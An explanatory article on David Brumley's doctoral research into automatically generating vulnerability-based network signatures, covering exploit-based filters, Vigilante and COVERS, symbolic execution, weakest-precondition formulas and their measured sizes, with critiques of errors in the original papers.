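# David Brumley's doctoral work on vulnerability-based signatures and weakest preconditions

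## Why filter by the flaw instead of by the attack

In network security, a signature is a test that labels an incoming message as harmful or harmless before a program reads it. In the early 2000s, people or tools made most signatures by picking out something recognisable in captured attack traffic. Between 2006 and 2008 David Brumley, then a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, developed ways to calculate signatures from the flawed program, so that these signatures could also match attacks nobody had yet seen. Security researchers call such a flaw a vulnerability, and an input that triggers it an exploit. Brumley's papers count any input that drives the program into an unsafe state as an exploit, even if it doesn't give the attacker control of the machine.

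Before his doctoral work, Brumley was assistant computer security officer at Stanford University, where he responded to more than a thousand incidents. In May 2006, *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* showed how to build a filter from a single captured attack. Brumley wrote it with his doctoral adviser, Dawn Song; James Newsome, also at Carnegie Mellon; and Hao Wang and Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. A 2007 paper by Brumley, Wang, Jha and Song used weakest preconditions, a tool from program verification, to cover many routes to the flaw in one formula. A 2008 paper showed how to generate exploits, as an attacker could, from the patches that vendors release. On 6 March 2008 Brumley, still a student, presented filters and patch-based exploits together in a talk titled "Analysis and Defense of Vulnerabilities in Binary Code", which Georgia Tech's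 *CS Faculty Candidate Seminar* page lists. He received his doctorate later that year, and bibliographies give his thesis the same title. "Binary" here means a program in compiled form, without its source code, which is how most commercial software reaches its users.

### Worms, and the patterns learned from them

A worm is a program that breaks into a computer through a vulnerability and then uses that computer to find and attack others. The Slammer worm struck Microsoft's SQL Server database in January 2003. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) report in *Vigilante* that it infected about 75,000 servers, with the number of infected machines doubling every 8.5 seconds and more than 90% of vulnerable hosts infected within ten minutes. If an engineer needed an hour to write a filter, nearly all of those hosts would already be infected by the time it was ready.

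Slammer's victims could have installed a patch that had been available for some time. In *Shield*, a Microsoft Research project, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2004) gave several reasons why administrators left systems unpatched. Patches often forced a restart, vendors had little time to test them, and some were hard to uninstall. Some administrators missed the announcement. They also cited an estimate that over 90% of attacks at the time exploited vulnerabilities that were already known.

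Researchers therefore tried to automate signature writing. Their tools gathered samples of an attack, compared them with ordinary traffic, and built an exploit-based signature from the byte strings that appeared only in the samples.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a server accepts messages made of the word HELLO, a space and a name, and copies the name into a 16-byte area of memory without checking its length. A longer name overwrites adjacent memory and, if it is long enough, the return address, which is the location where the processor will continue when the current function ends. An attacker sends a 200-byte name made up of repeated As, some machine code, and a new return address that points to the code. A learning tool extracts what a few captured copies share: HELLO, the As, the first bytes of the code, and the address.

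Of all these, only HELLO has to stay the same. Almost any byte can replace the As. The attacker can encrypt the code under a new key each time or write it with different instructions that have the same effect, and can often choose another address as well. Brumley and colleagues point out that free tools did this rewriting automatically by 2006. They call all such variation "polymorphic". A pattern that includes the As therefore misses the next version of the attack, but a pattern cut down to HELLO blocks every legitimate greeting.

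An attacker can also mislead a tool that learns signatures from attacks. Suppose every early attack includes the meaningless string "zq7" in the name. The string occurs in all the attacks and in no normal traffic, so the tool makes it part of the signature. The attacker then leaves the string out, and the signature misses the later attacks. Brumley and colleagues cite this "red-herring" attack as a weakness of Polygraph, a pattern learner that two of them, Newsome and Song, had published with Brad Karp the year before.

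A defender also cannot find out how many new attacks an exploit-based signature will miss. Counting its misses on a collection of captured attacks is easy, but the count applies only to that collection. The next attacker may have read the signature before writing the attack, so past samples are a poor guide.

### Earlier filters aimed at the flaw

The idea of filtering by the vulnerability predates Brumley's work, and the 2006 paper credits it to others. Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues had built a system around what they called "vulnerability-specific, exploit-generic" filters, or shields. A shield sits on the protected computer, between the network software and the vulnerable application. It follows the exchange of messages until the next one could do damage, then inspects that message. For Slammer, the shield only has to check whether a packet arriving at port 1434 is longer than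 the vulnerable buffer allows. Changing the worm's code doesn't affect the test, because the test never examines that code. In the HELLO example, a shield would measure the length of the name.

But someone who knows about the flaw and understands it, typically the program's vendor, has to write the shield. If a vulnerability is discovered only when a worm is already exploiting it, a handwritten filter will come as late as a patch.

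Two systems published in late 2005 generated signatures without a human author. Liang and Sekar described one of them, COVERS, that November in *Fast and Automated Generation of Attack Signatures*. The protected server runs with a randomised memory layout, so an attack that overwrites an address usually sends the program to an invalid location and crashes it. COVERS then searches recent network input for the bytes surrounding the corrupted address, works out which message field they came from, and generates a signature from an abnormal trait of that field, such as excessive length or binary data where text belongs. It normally needed only one attack sample and produced the signature in tens of milliseconds. Liang and Sekar reported no false positives on the attacks they studied.

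COVERS needs a few lines of specification for each message format, and it handles only memory errors. It also can't trace bytes in memory back to the input if the server decodes the input before copying it, because the two no longer match. Brumley and colleagues class it as a heuristic method that depends on properties of the exploit. That seems a little harsh for a signature based on field length, which would still match after most of the rewriting described above. But the length is still a symptom observed in one attack, and COVERS does not check it against the code that makes the length dangerous.

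Vigilante, the other 2005 system, was much closer to Brumley's approach. When a computer detects an attack, it broadcasts an alert containing the offending messages, and each recipient replays them in an isolated copy of its own software to confirm that it is vulnerable. To build a filter, Vigilante records how the program computes each value derived from the message during the replay. Whenever a jump depends on such a value, it also records the condition that made the program take that branch. In the paper's example, the program adds hexadecimal 10 to the first byte and compares the result with hexadecimal 31, so the first condition is msg[0] + 0x10 = 0x31. Each turn of a copying loop then adds the condition that one more byte is not zero. The filter joins all these conditions with "and".

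Costa and colleagues argue that such a filter has no false positives, since any message that meets every condition would make the program follow the same path, or sequence of instructions, to the same flaw. But the filter may be too specific because it covers only that path. A loop that runs 20 times and the same loop run 200 times count as two paths, although a programmer would see a single mistake in the code. Their filter for Slammer, for example, requires a longer run of non-zero bytes than the attack needs, so a shorter variant gets past it.

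To remedy this, they added a second, looser filter, made by dropping conditions according to rules of thumb. Messages that match the loose filter but not the strict one go to a slow and careful detector. Costa and colleagues also mentioned that they were working on program chopping, which isolates the part of a program between two points, to make the strict filter more general without losing its guarantee. Chopping is one of the techniques in the 2006 paper. The two groups were evidently moving toward similar methods, and Brumley and colleagues acknowledge that the Vigilante group independently developed signatures much like their own for a single path.

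The 2006 paper added a definition of what everyone was trying to approximate. It also treated the form of the signature as a choice, from a complete program down to a regular expression (the compact pattern notation many filters use), and extended coverage beyond the path of the captured attack.

### What a perfect signature would accept

The definition starts from an instruction and a condition, and the HELLO server shows why it needs both. The server's unsafe write happens at the instruction that copies one byte of the name into memory. Every greeting reaches that instruction, including "HELLO Ann", so a filter that flagged every message that reached it would block all the server's customers. Filtering on length alone would also block harmless messages. Suppose the server has a second command, NOTE, which copies its text into an area of 4,000 bytes. A 200-byte note is harmless, but a filter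 that flagged long text in any command would block it.

The filter has to check whether a write falls outside the area of memory meant for it. The instruction at which execution first becomes unsafe is the vulnerability point, and the test applied there is the vulnerability condition. For overflows of this kind, Brumley and colleagues suggest recording, for each pointer, the address *m* where its memory begins and the size *s* of that memory. A write to address *n* is safe if *m* ≤ *n* < *m* + *s*.

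In the example, *s* is 16. The copy also writes a zero byte to mark the end of the name, so a 15-letter name fills the area exactly. With a 16-letter name, the zero byte lands at *m* + 16, one byte past the end of the area. The server might well keep running normally, but the message is still an exploit under this condition.

Formally, a vulnerability is a pair (*P*, *c*), where *P* is the program and *c* the vulnerability condition. Write *T*(*P*, *x*) for the trace, the sequence of instructions that *P* executes on input *x*. The condition examines each instruction in turn, together with the state of the program at that moment, and returns either BENIGN or EXPLOIT. The language of the vulnerability is then the set of inputs whose traces satisfy the condition:

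L(*P*, *c*) = { *x* ∈ Σ* : *T*(*P*, *x*) ⊨ *c* }

Here Σ* is the set of all possible inputs, and ⊨ means "satisfies". In computer science, a "language" is a set of strings. For the HELLO server, the language consists of every message that begins with HELLO and a space and continues with at least 16 non-zero bytes.

A vulnerability signature is a function MATCH that takes an input and returns EXPLOIT or BENIGN without running *P*. It is perfect if it returns EXPLOIT for every input in L(*P*, *c*) and BENIGN for every other input. This definition does not depend on an attack's filler, machine code or return addresses, except where the program itself checks them. Because the program determines L(*P*, *c*), one can reason about a signature's errors over all inputs instead of counting them on a sample.

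But the language depends on *c*, which the authors take as given. If they had chosen "no write may touch a return address", the language would exclude the 16-letter name but still include the 200-byte attack. A perfect signature is perfect only for one condition, so it offers no protection against a bug of another type, or against the same bug if the condition describes it badly.

### Which errors to accept

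A signature can be wrong in two ways, and the papers name the absence of each. A signature is sound if it never flags a harmless input: whenever *x* lies outside L(*P*, *c*), MATCH returns BENIGN. It is complete if it misses no exploit: whenever *x* lies inside, MATCH returns EXPLOIT. (People who build bug-finding tools often use "sound" for a tool that misses nothing, which is nearly the reverse.)

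Brumley and colleagues chose to keep soundness and tolerate missed exploits. That choice makes sense for a filter that software writes and installs without human review. A missed exploit leaves the server about as exposed as it was before, whereas a false alarm turns away legitimate users on every machine that received the filter. Costa and colleagues believed that nobody would deploy automatic containment unless its false positive rate was negligible. Brumley made the same case in the 2008 talk, whose abstract on the Georgia Tech page describes filters that remove only exploits and are "thus safe to automatically deploy".

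Missed exploits are also easier to repair. A sound signature for one path accepts a subset of L(*P*, *c*), so joining the signatures for several paths with "or" produces one that accepts more exploits and still no harmless input. A defender can put out a narrow filter within seconds and widen it as the analysis reaches more paths. The 2006 paper also sketches the opposite policy, which starts with a signature that accepts everything and then removes the inputs that lead to a benign outcome. If that procedure is stopped halfway, the filter misses no exploits but blocks a good deal of harmless traffic.

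The paper cites Rice's theorem to argue that no representation other than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general program, can be both sound and complete. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

Taken literally, the sentence is too strong. The HELLO server has an exact signature far simpler than a general program: a regular expression that matches HELLO, a space and 16 non-zero bytes. The impossibility applies to a representation that would be exact for every flaw. Imagine a server that runs its input as a program and overflows a buffer only if that program stops. An exact signature for this server would have to recognise which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no test that always finishes can do so. Regular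 expressions and formulas without loops always finish, so neither can be exact here. A signature that is a full program can avoid wrong results, but on some inputs it may never give a result.

Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can confirm, for every program, that a proposed signature is exact, even when a simple exact signature exists.

Real servers are less contrived than the example above, and real messages have a maximum length. The set of possible messages is therefore finite, and a regular expression can describe any finite set, if only by listing every message in it. The practical difficulties are the size of the list and the work of computing it. Much of that work comes from loops, which can give a short program an unlimited number of paths to the same bad write.

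## Building a filter from one captured attack

The 2006 method copes with loops by starting with the single path that an attack has already taken. Brumley and colleagues assume that a detector has caught an exploit at some site. The site supplies the binary, the exploit, a trace of the instructions that the binary executed while processing the exploit, and a vulnerability condition for that type of bug. The tool builds a filter for the path in the trace, then widens it by analysing other paths. They call single-path coverage "monomorphic" (MEP) and many-path coverage "polymorphic" (PEP).

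The paper's running example is a small function, get_url. It reads a ten-byte request consisting of the letter g in either case, any number of spaces, and a URL. It reserves a four-byte buffer for the URL and copies characters into it one at a time until it reaches a space, without checking whether they fit. The captured attack is "g /AAAA". Its URL has five characters, so the function writes the fifth one past the end of the buffer.

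### From machine code to a smaller program

Before any attack arrives, the tool disassembles the binary and translates it into an intermediate representation, a simpler language in which every effect of an instruction is explicit. On the x86 processors of ordinary PCs, an addition also sets several one-bit flags, which record facts such as whether the result was zero. A later jump may depend on one of these flags, although the assembly code for the addition does not show it. More than 60 x86 instructions test or set flags in this way. Registers also overlap, so changing the 8-bit register al changes the 32-bit register eax. The translator writes out each effect as a separate statement, because a missing one could make the filter wrong.

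Once an attack arrives, the tool computes the chop, the part of the program between reading the input and the vulnerability point. It takes a graph in which each function has an arrow to every function it calls, and adds an arrow from the function that contains the flaw back to the function that reads the input. This creates a loop, and the tool keeps every function that can both reach these two functions and be reached from them.

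Indirect jumps complicate the calculation because the program works out their targets while it runs, so in principle they could lead anywhere. The tool ignores them until it has the chop, then assumes that they land inside it. The chop can therefore miss a function that the program reaches only through an indirect jump. It can also be too large. For ATPhttpd, a small web server that the authors tested, the calculation took 30 microseconds but kept 88% of all functions, including those in libraries.

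### A filter in the form of a program

The chop itself can serve as a signature. The tool makes every branch that cannot lead to the flaw return BENIGN, and at the vulnerability point it inserts a check that returns EXPLOIT if the vulnerability condition holds. Brumley and his coauthors call the result a Turing machine signature. For get_url, it contains almost the whole function, leaving out a line that capitalizes the first letter because that line has no effect on the overflow.

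The signature printed in the paper contains a mistake. It returns EXPLOIT when the copying loop reaches a character at position 4 or later in the input, counting from 0, but the g and the spaces also take up positions. In the input "g ABC ", with a space at the end, the letters A, B and C are at positions 2, 3 and 4. The signature therefore returns EXPLOIT at C, although get_url would write only three bytes into its four-byte buffer. Without the final space, get_url would go on copying whatever followed C in memory. With three spaces after the g, even a one-letter URL triggers the filter.

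The check has to count the bytes written instead of the position in the input:

```
if input[0] is neither 'g' nor 'G': return BENIGN
i = 1;  n = 0
while input[i] is a space:  i = i + 1
while input[i] is not a space:
    if n >= 4: return EXPLOIT
    n = n + 1;  i = i + 1
return BENIGN
```

Here *i* is the position in the input and *n* is the number of bytes already copied, so the signature returns EXPLOIT only at the fifth copy. The printed test never misses an overflow, but it causes false alarms, the error the authors wanted to rule out. Their single-path version of the same program is also off by one, because it returns EXPLOIT after four URL characters, which just fit. Both errors look like slips in preparing the example, since the paper's other signatures for get_url count to five.

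A signature in this form can be exact, but it takes a lot of computation to run and may never return a result. Costa, Castro and colleagues (2007), who developed the rival filter generator Bouncer at Microsoft Research, objected that such filters have high overhead because an imprecise chop can include most of the original program and the defender must set up the filter's state again before each message.

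### Conditions on the input

To remove the loops, the tool turns a path into a list of conditions on the input, much as Vigilante does. In this technique, called forward symbolic execution, the tool runs the path with symbols i0, i1, i2 and so on in place of the input bytes. It substitutes the resulting expressions into later calculations. If the program computes x = a + i0 and then y = x × z, and the path takes a jump that requires y to be zero, the tool adds the condition (a + i0) × z = 0.

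Programs reuse names and memory, so the tool needs some bookkeeping. It gives every assignment a fresh name, and x = x + 1 becomes x2 = x1 + 1. It treats a write to memory as the creation of a new memory. If the program stores the value *D* at address *A*, the new memory *M*′ is

*M*′ = λaddr. ITE(addr = *A*, *D*, *M*[addr])

ITE stands for "if, then, else". A read from *M*′ gives *D* if the address is *A*, and otherwise gives what the old memory *M* held at that address.

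The captured attack, "g /AAAA", follows a path that requires i0 to be g or G, i1 to be a space, and i2 to i6 to be characters other than spaces. Any input that meets these conditions makes get_url copy five characters into four bytes. "G hello" is therefore also an exploit, though it shares only the space with the captured attack. But if the attacker types two spaces after the g, i2 is a space, so the loop that skips spaces runs once more and the filter misses the attack.

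A many-path signature adds the missing paths as alternatives. A ten-byte input has room for at most four spaces before a five-character URL, so the first byte must be g or G and one of these must hold:

- bytes 1 to 5 are not spaces;
- byte 1 is a space and bytes 2 to 6 are not;
- bytes 1 and 2 are spaces and bytes 3 to 7 are not;
- bytes 1 to 3 are spaces and bytes 4 to 8 are not;
- bytes 1 to 4 are spaces and bytes 5 to 9 are not.

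The tool gets these alternatives by unrolling the loops, replacing each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. In get_url, the length of the input sets that number. In most programs, someone has to choose a limit, and an exploit that needs more iterations gets past the filter. The formula also grows as the tool adds paths one by one, which is the problem Brumley took up in 2007.

### From conditions to a pattern

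The tool can also convert the conditions into a regular expression by passing them to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a formula or shows that none exist. The prototype uses CBMC, a tool for checking C programs. It gives CBMC the assertion that no input satisfies the vulnerability condition, and CBMC either confirms this or produces a counterexample, which is an exploit. Repeating the query yields more exploits, and the signature is a list of them joined by "or". If the only solutions were 00, 01 and 21, the pattern would be 00|01|21.

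But such lists quickly become impossible to write out. The five URL characters in the captured attack can each be any of 255 byte values, which makes more than a trillion combinations. To reduce the work, the tool splits a path into sub-paths that do not use each other's results, solves each one separately, and joins the resulting patterns. As a shortcut within each sub-path, it replaces a byte with a wildcard that matches anything if the byte still appears unconstrained after three solutions.

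This shortcut can break soundness. Suppose the solver proposes A, then B, then C for the first character of the URL in get_url. The tool treats the byte as free and replaces it with a wildcard, even though it cannot be a space. If the same happens to all five characters, the pattern accepts "g AB CD", but get_url copies only "AB" from that input and stops. Brumley and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may introduce false positives and say that a user can turn it off, but the tool would then have to list every solution.

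Where code compares the input directly with fixed values, such as keywords, the tool can avoid the solver. It uses data-flow analysis, a technique from compilers, to work out which strings each block of code accepts and to combine them where branches meet. The first test in get_url, for instance, gives "g or G" for the first byte. For the whole function the tool produced this pattern:

`[gG][ ]*[^ ]{5,}`

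The pattern matches an upper- or lowercase g, then any number of spaces, then at least five characters that are not spaces. The paper writes the first part as `[g|G]`, which in standard notation would also accept a vertical bar. The pattern would still be exact if get_url accepted longer requests, but the five alternatives above match at most ten bytes.

### Accuracy and matching cost

Regular expressions work so well on get_url because its flaw depends only on a run of characters. They cannot compactly express that a checksum is correct, or that one byte is smaller than another. The paper's general comparison, for a program of length *N* and a signature of size *S*, is as follows.

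| Form | Accuracy | Time to create | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program (Turing machine) | Can be exact | Polynomial in *N* | No guaranteed limit |
| Symbolic constraints | Approximates loops and memory | Polynomial in *N* | Polynomial in *S* |
| Regular expression | Least expressive | Polynomial to exponential in *N* | Linear in *S* |

Generating a regular expression can take exponential time because the solver has to find all the inputs that satisfy the constraints. Checking a single input is usually far easier. The expression can also be exponentially long, which makes linear-time matching less of an advantage than it sounds.

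The conference paper lists the complexity of matching constraints as polynomial, but the longer technical report lists it as PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe they have no fast general solution.

The difference depends on quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there is some". In the five alternatives for get_url, every symbol stands for a byte of the message, so a filter can put in the actual bytes and evaluate each comparison once. But the prototype could also describe a loop through its counter, with a condition such as "input[c] is a space, where c is at least 1". The message doesn't supply a value for c, so the filter has to consider the possible values. One such variable with a small range adds little work, but when "for every" and "there is some"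 alternate over many variables, the number of combinations can grow exponentially. The polynomial figure therefore applies to formulas without quantifiers, which a tool can obtain by unrolling every loop to a fixed limit.

### Tests on two servers

Brumley and colleagues tested single-path signatures on two real programs. For ATPhttpd, the vulnerability condition was that no write may touch a return address. By the authors' own account, an exploit must use the method GET or HEAD in any mixture of capitals and small letters. The requested file name must be longer than 677 characters and begin with exactly one slash. It must not contain "/../" or end in "/..". The tool split the captured path into ten sub-paths and solved them in about 0.12 seconds each, or a little over a second in all. With the brackets corrected as before, it produced this pattern:

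`[gG][eE][tT][ ]/.{423}//.{3}/.{386}`

The authors call the pattern "almost perfect" and say that their signatures "will catch all exploit variants". The second claim is not true of this pattern, which misses every attack that uses HEAD. It also requires 816 characters after GET and the space, although a name of 678 characters is enough to trigger the flaw, and the characters at positions 425, 426 and 430 must be slashes.

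Brumley and his coauthors explain that these slashes occur in the captured attack and that the server tests for them along its path. Their spacing fits a common piece of Linux attack code, which launches a command shell by storing the texts "//sh" and "/bin" one after the other. If the slashes come from that code, the filter has kept a trace of it. An attacker could probably get past the filter by encrypting the code, which would change those bytes, or by sending a long name made of As just to crash the server. Brumley and his coauthors fault earlier signatures for missing the second variant.

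The pattern is not strictly sound either. Its wildcards accept a second slash at the start of the name, or "/../" in the middle, both of which the paper's conditions exclude. This would rarely matter in practice, because few legitimate requests are that long and have slashes in those places.

The other program was BIND, a widely used server for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Its flaw was in the code that handles signed requests, and the sample attack came from the Lion worm. The filter requires certain bytes to be zero, including bytes 268 and 500, where the two questions in the worm's message end, and requires bytes 505 to 507 to contain the code for a signature record. But according to the paper, the position of this record depends on other fields in the request. An attacker could move it by changing the length of a question, and the filter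 would miss the attack.

Brumley and his coauthors ran the BIND signature against one million requests recorded at a busy DNS server and found no false positives. This is good evidence that the filter would not interfere with ordinary traffic of that kind, but the test was easy because most DNS requests are much shorter than 500 bytes and could not match. They also checked that the signature contained every condition needed for an exploit, but they did not report trying it on altered attacks.

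Some of the remaining risk came from the prototype's lack of alias analysis, which determines whether two pointers can refer to the same place in memory. The prototype assumed that they never do. If a program wrote a byte through one pointer and read it back through another, the tool would use the old value in its conditions, and the filter could flag harmless messages or miss exploits. Brumley and his colleagues checked by hand that none of the prototype's limitations had affected their results. A manual check is reasonable for two test programs, but it would not work for a system that installs filters automatically within seconds. In the journal version of the work, *Theory and Techniques for Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2008) promise signatures "guaranteed to have zero false positives". The 2006 prototype could not give that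 guarantee with its wildcard shortcut turned on and aliases ignored.

The prototype could not yet generate many-path signatures for real programs. It could analyse several paths at once only in functions of moderate size, and ATPhttpd and BIND both used very large library functions, with several thousand blocks of code. Brumley and his colleagues therefore compiled get_url and generated its many-path signature in about 1.5 seconds. This confirms that the steps work together on a binary, but get_url has only two short loops.

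In 2009 Caballero, Liang and colleagues, including Dawn Song, a co-author of the 2006 paper, wrote in *Towards Generating High Coverage Vulnerability-Based Signatures with Protocol-Level Constraint-Guided Exploration* that the 2006 signatures covered one path and that an attacker could evade them by changing the length or order of fields. Their trace of an attack on ATPhttpd suggests why. It produced 6,034 conditions, all but ten of them from code that split the request into fields. The 2009 team could discard those parsing conditions because they used a separate parser for the message format. Their tool then explored every remaining branch in 282 seconds. The 2006 tool had no description of the format, so details of how one request was laid out became part of its filter.

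Brumley presented the 2006 paper in Oakland that May. In *Academics Create Automatic Signature Generation Prototype*, a news report for the trade publication *eWeek*, Naraine (2006) described the work as "highly theoretical and unproven in real world scenarios". Naraine also gave the time to generate a signature as a tenth of a second, roughly the figure for one sub-path of ATPhttpd, and repeated Brumley's claim that the tests had produced no false positives or false negatives. Naraine's caution was justified, because a year later Costa and colleagues wrote that the 2006 techniques for generating constraints and regular expressions did not scale to real programs, citing Brumley's next paper.

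## Covering many paths with one weakest-precondition formula

Each two-way branch can double the number of paths through a program, so *b* branches can give 2ᵇ paths, which is more than a million for twenty branches. The 2006 method used a separate formula for each path and joined the formulas with "or", although the paths usually share most of their code. In July 2007, at the Computer Security Foundations Symposium in Venice, Brumley, Wang, Jha and Song presented *Creating Vulnerability Signatures Using Weakest Preconditions*, which showed how to cover all the paths with a single compact formula.

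A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's starting state that guarantees a chosen condition at the end. If a program doubles *x* and the result must be greater than 10, the weakest precondition is *x* > 5. The condition *x* > 100 also guarantees the result, but it excludes many values that work. Edsger Dijkstra introduced the calculation in 1975, and program verifiers use it to determine when a program will run without errors.

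Brumley's team used the vulnerability condition as the postcondition, so the weakest precondition describes the inputs that bring the program to the flaw in an unsafe state. Every input that meets this precondition leads to the unsafe state, so it excludes harmless inputs. Because it is the least restrictive such condition, it also includes every exploit on the paths it covers.

### Working backwards from the flaw

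The calculation needs a program made of a few simple kinds of statement, but a binary is full of jumps. The tool therefore unrolls the loops in the chop, so that no jump leads backwards, and turns each conditional jump into a choice between two branches. Each branch begins with an "assume" statement giving the condition under which the program takes it. "If *B* then *S* else *T*" becomes

(assume *B*; *S*) □ (assume not *B*; *T*)

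where □ marks the choice. Dijkstra called this style of notation guarded commands.

The tool then works backward from the flaw to the input. In the rules below, *Q* is the condition that must hold after a statement *S*, and wp(*S*, *Q*) is the weakest precondition of *S* for *Q*.

| Statement | Weakest precondition for *Q* |
|---|---|
| *x* := *E* (assignment) | *Q*, with *E* in place of *x* |
| assume *E* | *E* ⇒ *Q* |
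| assert *E* | *E* ∧ *Q* |
| *S*; *T* (sequence) | wp(*S*, wp(*T*, *Q*)) |
| *S* □ *T* (choice) | wp(*S*, *Q*) ∧ wp(*T*, *Q*) |

The symbol ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, explains the difference between "assert" and "assume". The program has gone wrong if the condition in an "assert" is false, whereas a false condition in an "assume" means that execution doesn't continue along that branch, so there is no result to check.

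The 2007 paper's example uses an array of 15 elements, numbered 0 to 14. The program takes the absolute value of *x*, divides it by 16 and uses the remainder as the index. In outline:

```
if x < 0:  y = (-x) % 16
else:      y = x % 16
access array[y]
```

The index can be anything from 0 to 15, and only 15 is outside the array, so the calculation starts with *y* = 15. In the first branch, the assignment rule replaces *y* with (−*x*) % 16, and the assume rule adds "*x* < 0 implies". The second branch works the same way, and the choice rule joins the two results:

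(*x* < 0 ⇒ (−*x*) % 16 = 15) ∧ (*x* ≥ 0 ⇒ *x* % 16 = 15)

Brumley's team names 15 and −15 as the exploits. The formula also correctly accepts 31 and −31, which leave the same remainder of 15. If *x* is a 32-bit integer, one value in sixteen is an exploit, or about 268 million values. A list of solutions, like the ones the 2006 tool collected from its solver, would need an entry for each exploit.

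### Branches that leave the chop

Suppose the program first rejects every *x* greater than 100. The code that rejects these values cannot lead to the flaw, so the chop leaves it out. If the tool simply dropped that branch, it would be left with "assume *x* ≤ 100" followed by the rest of the program. Write *F* for the formula above. The result would be

*x* ≤ 100 ⇒ *F*

This is true for *x* = 200, because an implication with a false left side is true whatever is on the right ("vacuously true"). The filter would therefore block 200 and every other value that the program safely rejects.

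To prevent this, the tool keeps the branch and ends it with "assert false". The formula becomes

(*x* > 100 ⇒ false) ∧ (*x* ≤ 100 ⇒ *F*)

which is the same as *x* ≤ 100 ∧ *F*. The filter now lets 200 through. It also lets 111 through, although 111 leaves a remainder of 15, because the program rejects it before using it as an index. In ordinary verification, reaching "assert false" means that the program has a bug. Here it means that the input is harmless, or at least does not reach this flaw.

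Unrolled loops need the same treatment. After the last copy of a loop's body, an input that needs another iteration must reach "assert false". The filter then misses any exploit that needs more iterations, but it doesn't block harmless inputs.

### Keeping the formula small

Applied directly, the rules can still produce an enormous formula, partly because of substitution. For example, a program might make the three assignments *b* = *a* + *a*, *c* = *b* + *b* and *d* = *c* + *c*, with the end condition *d* = 80. The assignment rule first replaces *d* with *c* + *c*, then each *c* with *b* + *b*, and finally each *b* with *a* + *a*, which leaves eight copies of *a* in the formula. Thirty assignments of this kind would produce more than a billion copies.

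The solution is to give every assignment a fresh name, as the 2006 tool already did, and turn it into an assumption such as "assume *b* = *a* + *a*". Each equation then appears only once. The extra names need not slow the filter much, because it can calculate *b* from *a*, then *c* from *b*, then *d* from *c*.

The other cause is the choice rule, which copies *Q* into both branches. If a program has ten "if" statements in a row, the condition at the end appears 1,024 times. In 2001 Flanagan and Saxe described a way to avoid this for the Extended Static Checker for Java, a tool that looks for errors in Java programs. Leino later showed that their method amounts to a weakest-precondition calculation that uses one extra identity:

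wp(*P*, *Q*) = wp(*P*, true) ∧ (wlp(*P*, false) ∨ *Q*)

Here *P* is a piece of the program, ∨ means "or", and wlp stands for "weakest liberal precondition", which does not require the program to terminate properly. Once the tool has unrolled all the loops, every run ends, so wlp differs from wp only in allowing failed assertions.

The first part, wp(*P*, true), requires that no assertion fails. The second part, wlp(*P*, false), is true when execution cannot reach the end of *P* normally. The whole formula requires that no assertion fails and that, if execution reaches the end, *Q* holds. It contains *Q* only once, no matter how many branches *P* has.

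The identity holds only if *P* leaves every variable unchanged. Suppose *P* adds 1 to *x*, and *Q* is *x* = 5. The weakest precondition is *x* = 4, but the identity would give *x* = 5. The tool therefore has to turn assignments into assumptions before using the identity.

Leino also considered the simpler remedy of naming *Q* and using that name in both branches. This keeps the formula short, but an automatic prover would still have to work through *Q* for each branch. The repeated work might not matter much for a filter that checks one message at a time, but it could substantially slow a solver searching for an input, as in Brumley's later work on generating attacks.

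With the identity, the formula's size is at most proportional to *n*², where *n* is the size of the program after unrolling. The calculation adds a condition for each part of the program, and each condition's length is at most proportional to *n*. Flanagan and Saxe reported that growth was close to linear in practice. Brumley's team adopted this method and bound; their own contribution was to apply them to binaries and use the result as a signature.

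### The measured sizes

Brumley's team calculated formula sizes for four programs: ATPhttpd and BIND, which they had already used in 2006; iwconfig, which configures wireless network cards on Linux; and Samba, which shares files with Windows computers. They compared the new formulas with those from forward symbolic execution, which handles each path separately. The ATPhttpd results, measured in number of terms, show how much the library code affects formula size.

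| Treatment of library functions | Weakest precondition | Forward symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by summaries | 16,316 | 96,658 |
| Analysed in full | 4.32 × 10¹¹ | 5.75 × 10¹⁸ |

A summary is a short description of what a function does, used in place of its code. With summaries, the new formula is about a sixth the size of the old one. Without them, it is about 13 million times smaller than the old one, but still far too large to use, since it would fill 432 gigabytes even at one byte per term. The team presumably calculated these sizes without writing the formulas out.

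According to the paper's text, the formulas were 15 to 16% larger than the unrolled programs, but the numbers in its table work out to roughly 2 to 13%. Both ranges are far below the quadratic worst case. The main obstacle is the size of *n*, which counts every copy of a loop's body and every copy of a function that the tool inserts where the program calls it. If one function calls another twice, that one calls a third twice, and so on for 20 levels, the unrolled program contains more than a million copies of the last function, and even a formula only slightly larger than that program is unmanageable.

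The team measured only size. They didn't try the signatures on altered attacks or time how long it took to check a message. Their claim that the signatures miss fewer exploits rests on the argument that a smaller formula leaves room for more paths. The argument is sound, but the measurements do not show what share of the exploits for ATPhttpd or Samba follow the covered paths.

In the 2008 journal version of the 2006 work, Brumley and colleagues also present techniques for flaws that an attacker can reach by several paths. They extend signature creation to any vulnerability that a monitor can detect while the program runs, but do not guarantee that the signatures catch every exploit.

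### Loops, indirect jumps and memory

Program verifiers often use a loop invariant instead of unrolling a loop to a fixed limit. A loop invariant is a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every iteration. For the loop in get_url that skips spaces, an invariant is "every byte from position 1 to position *i* − 1 is a space". It holds for any number of spaces, so one condition could replace all the unrolled copies of the loop.

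But someone has to find the invariant, and no algorithm can find a suitable one for every loop. Programmers can write invariants into source code, but binaries don't include them. An invariant like this one can also reintroduce the quantifiers that made some of the 2006 constraints slow to check.

Indirect jumps, already a difficulty for the 2006 chop, are a separate problem. To turn an indirect jump into a choice, the tool needs a list of the jump's possible destinations. If the list omits a destination, the signature misses exploits, and if it includes too many, *n* grows. In 2009, Caballero and colleagues thought that indirect jumps, pointers and loops made it hard to analyze binaries precisely without running them.

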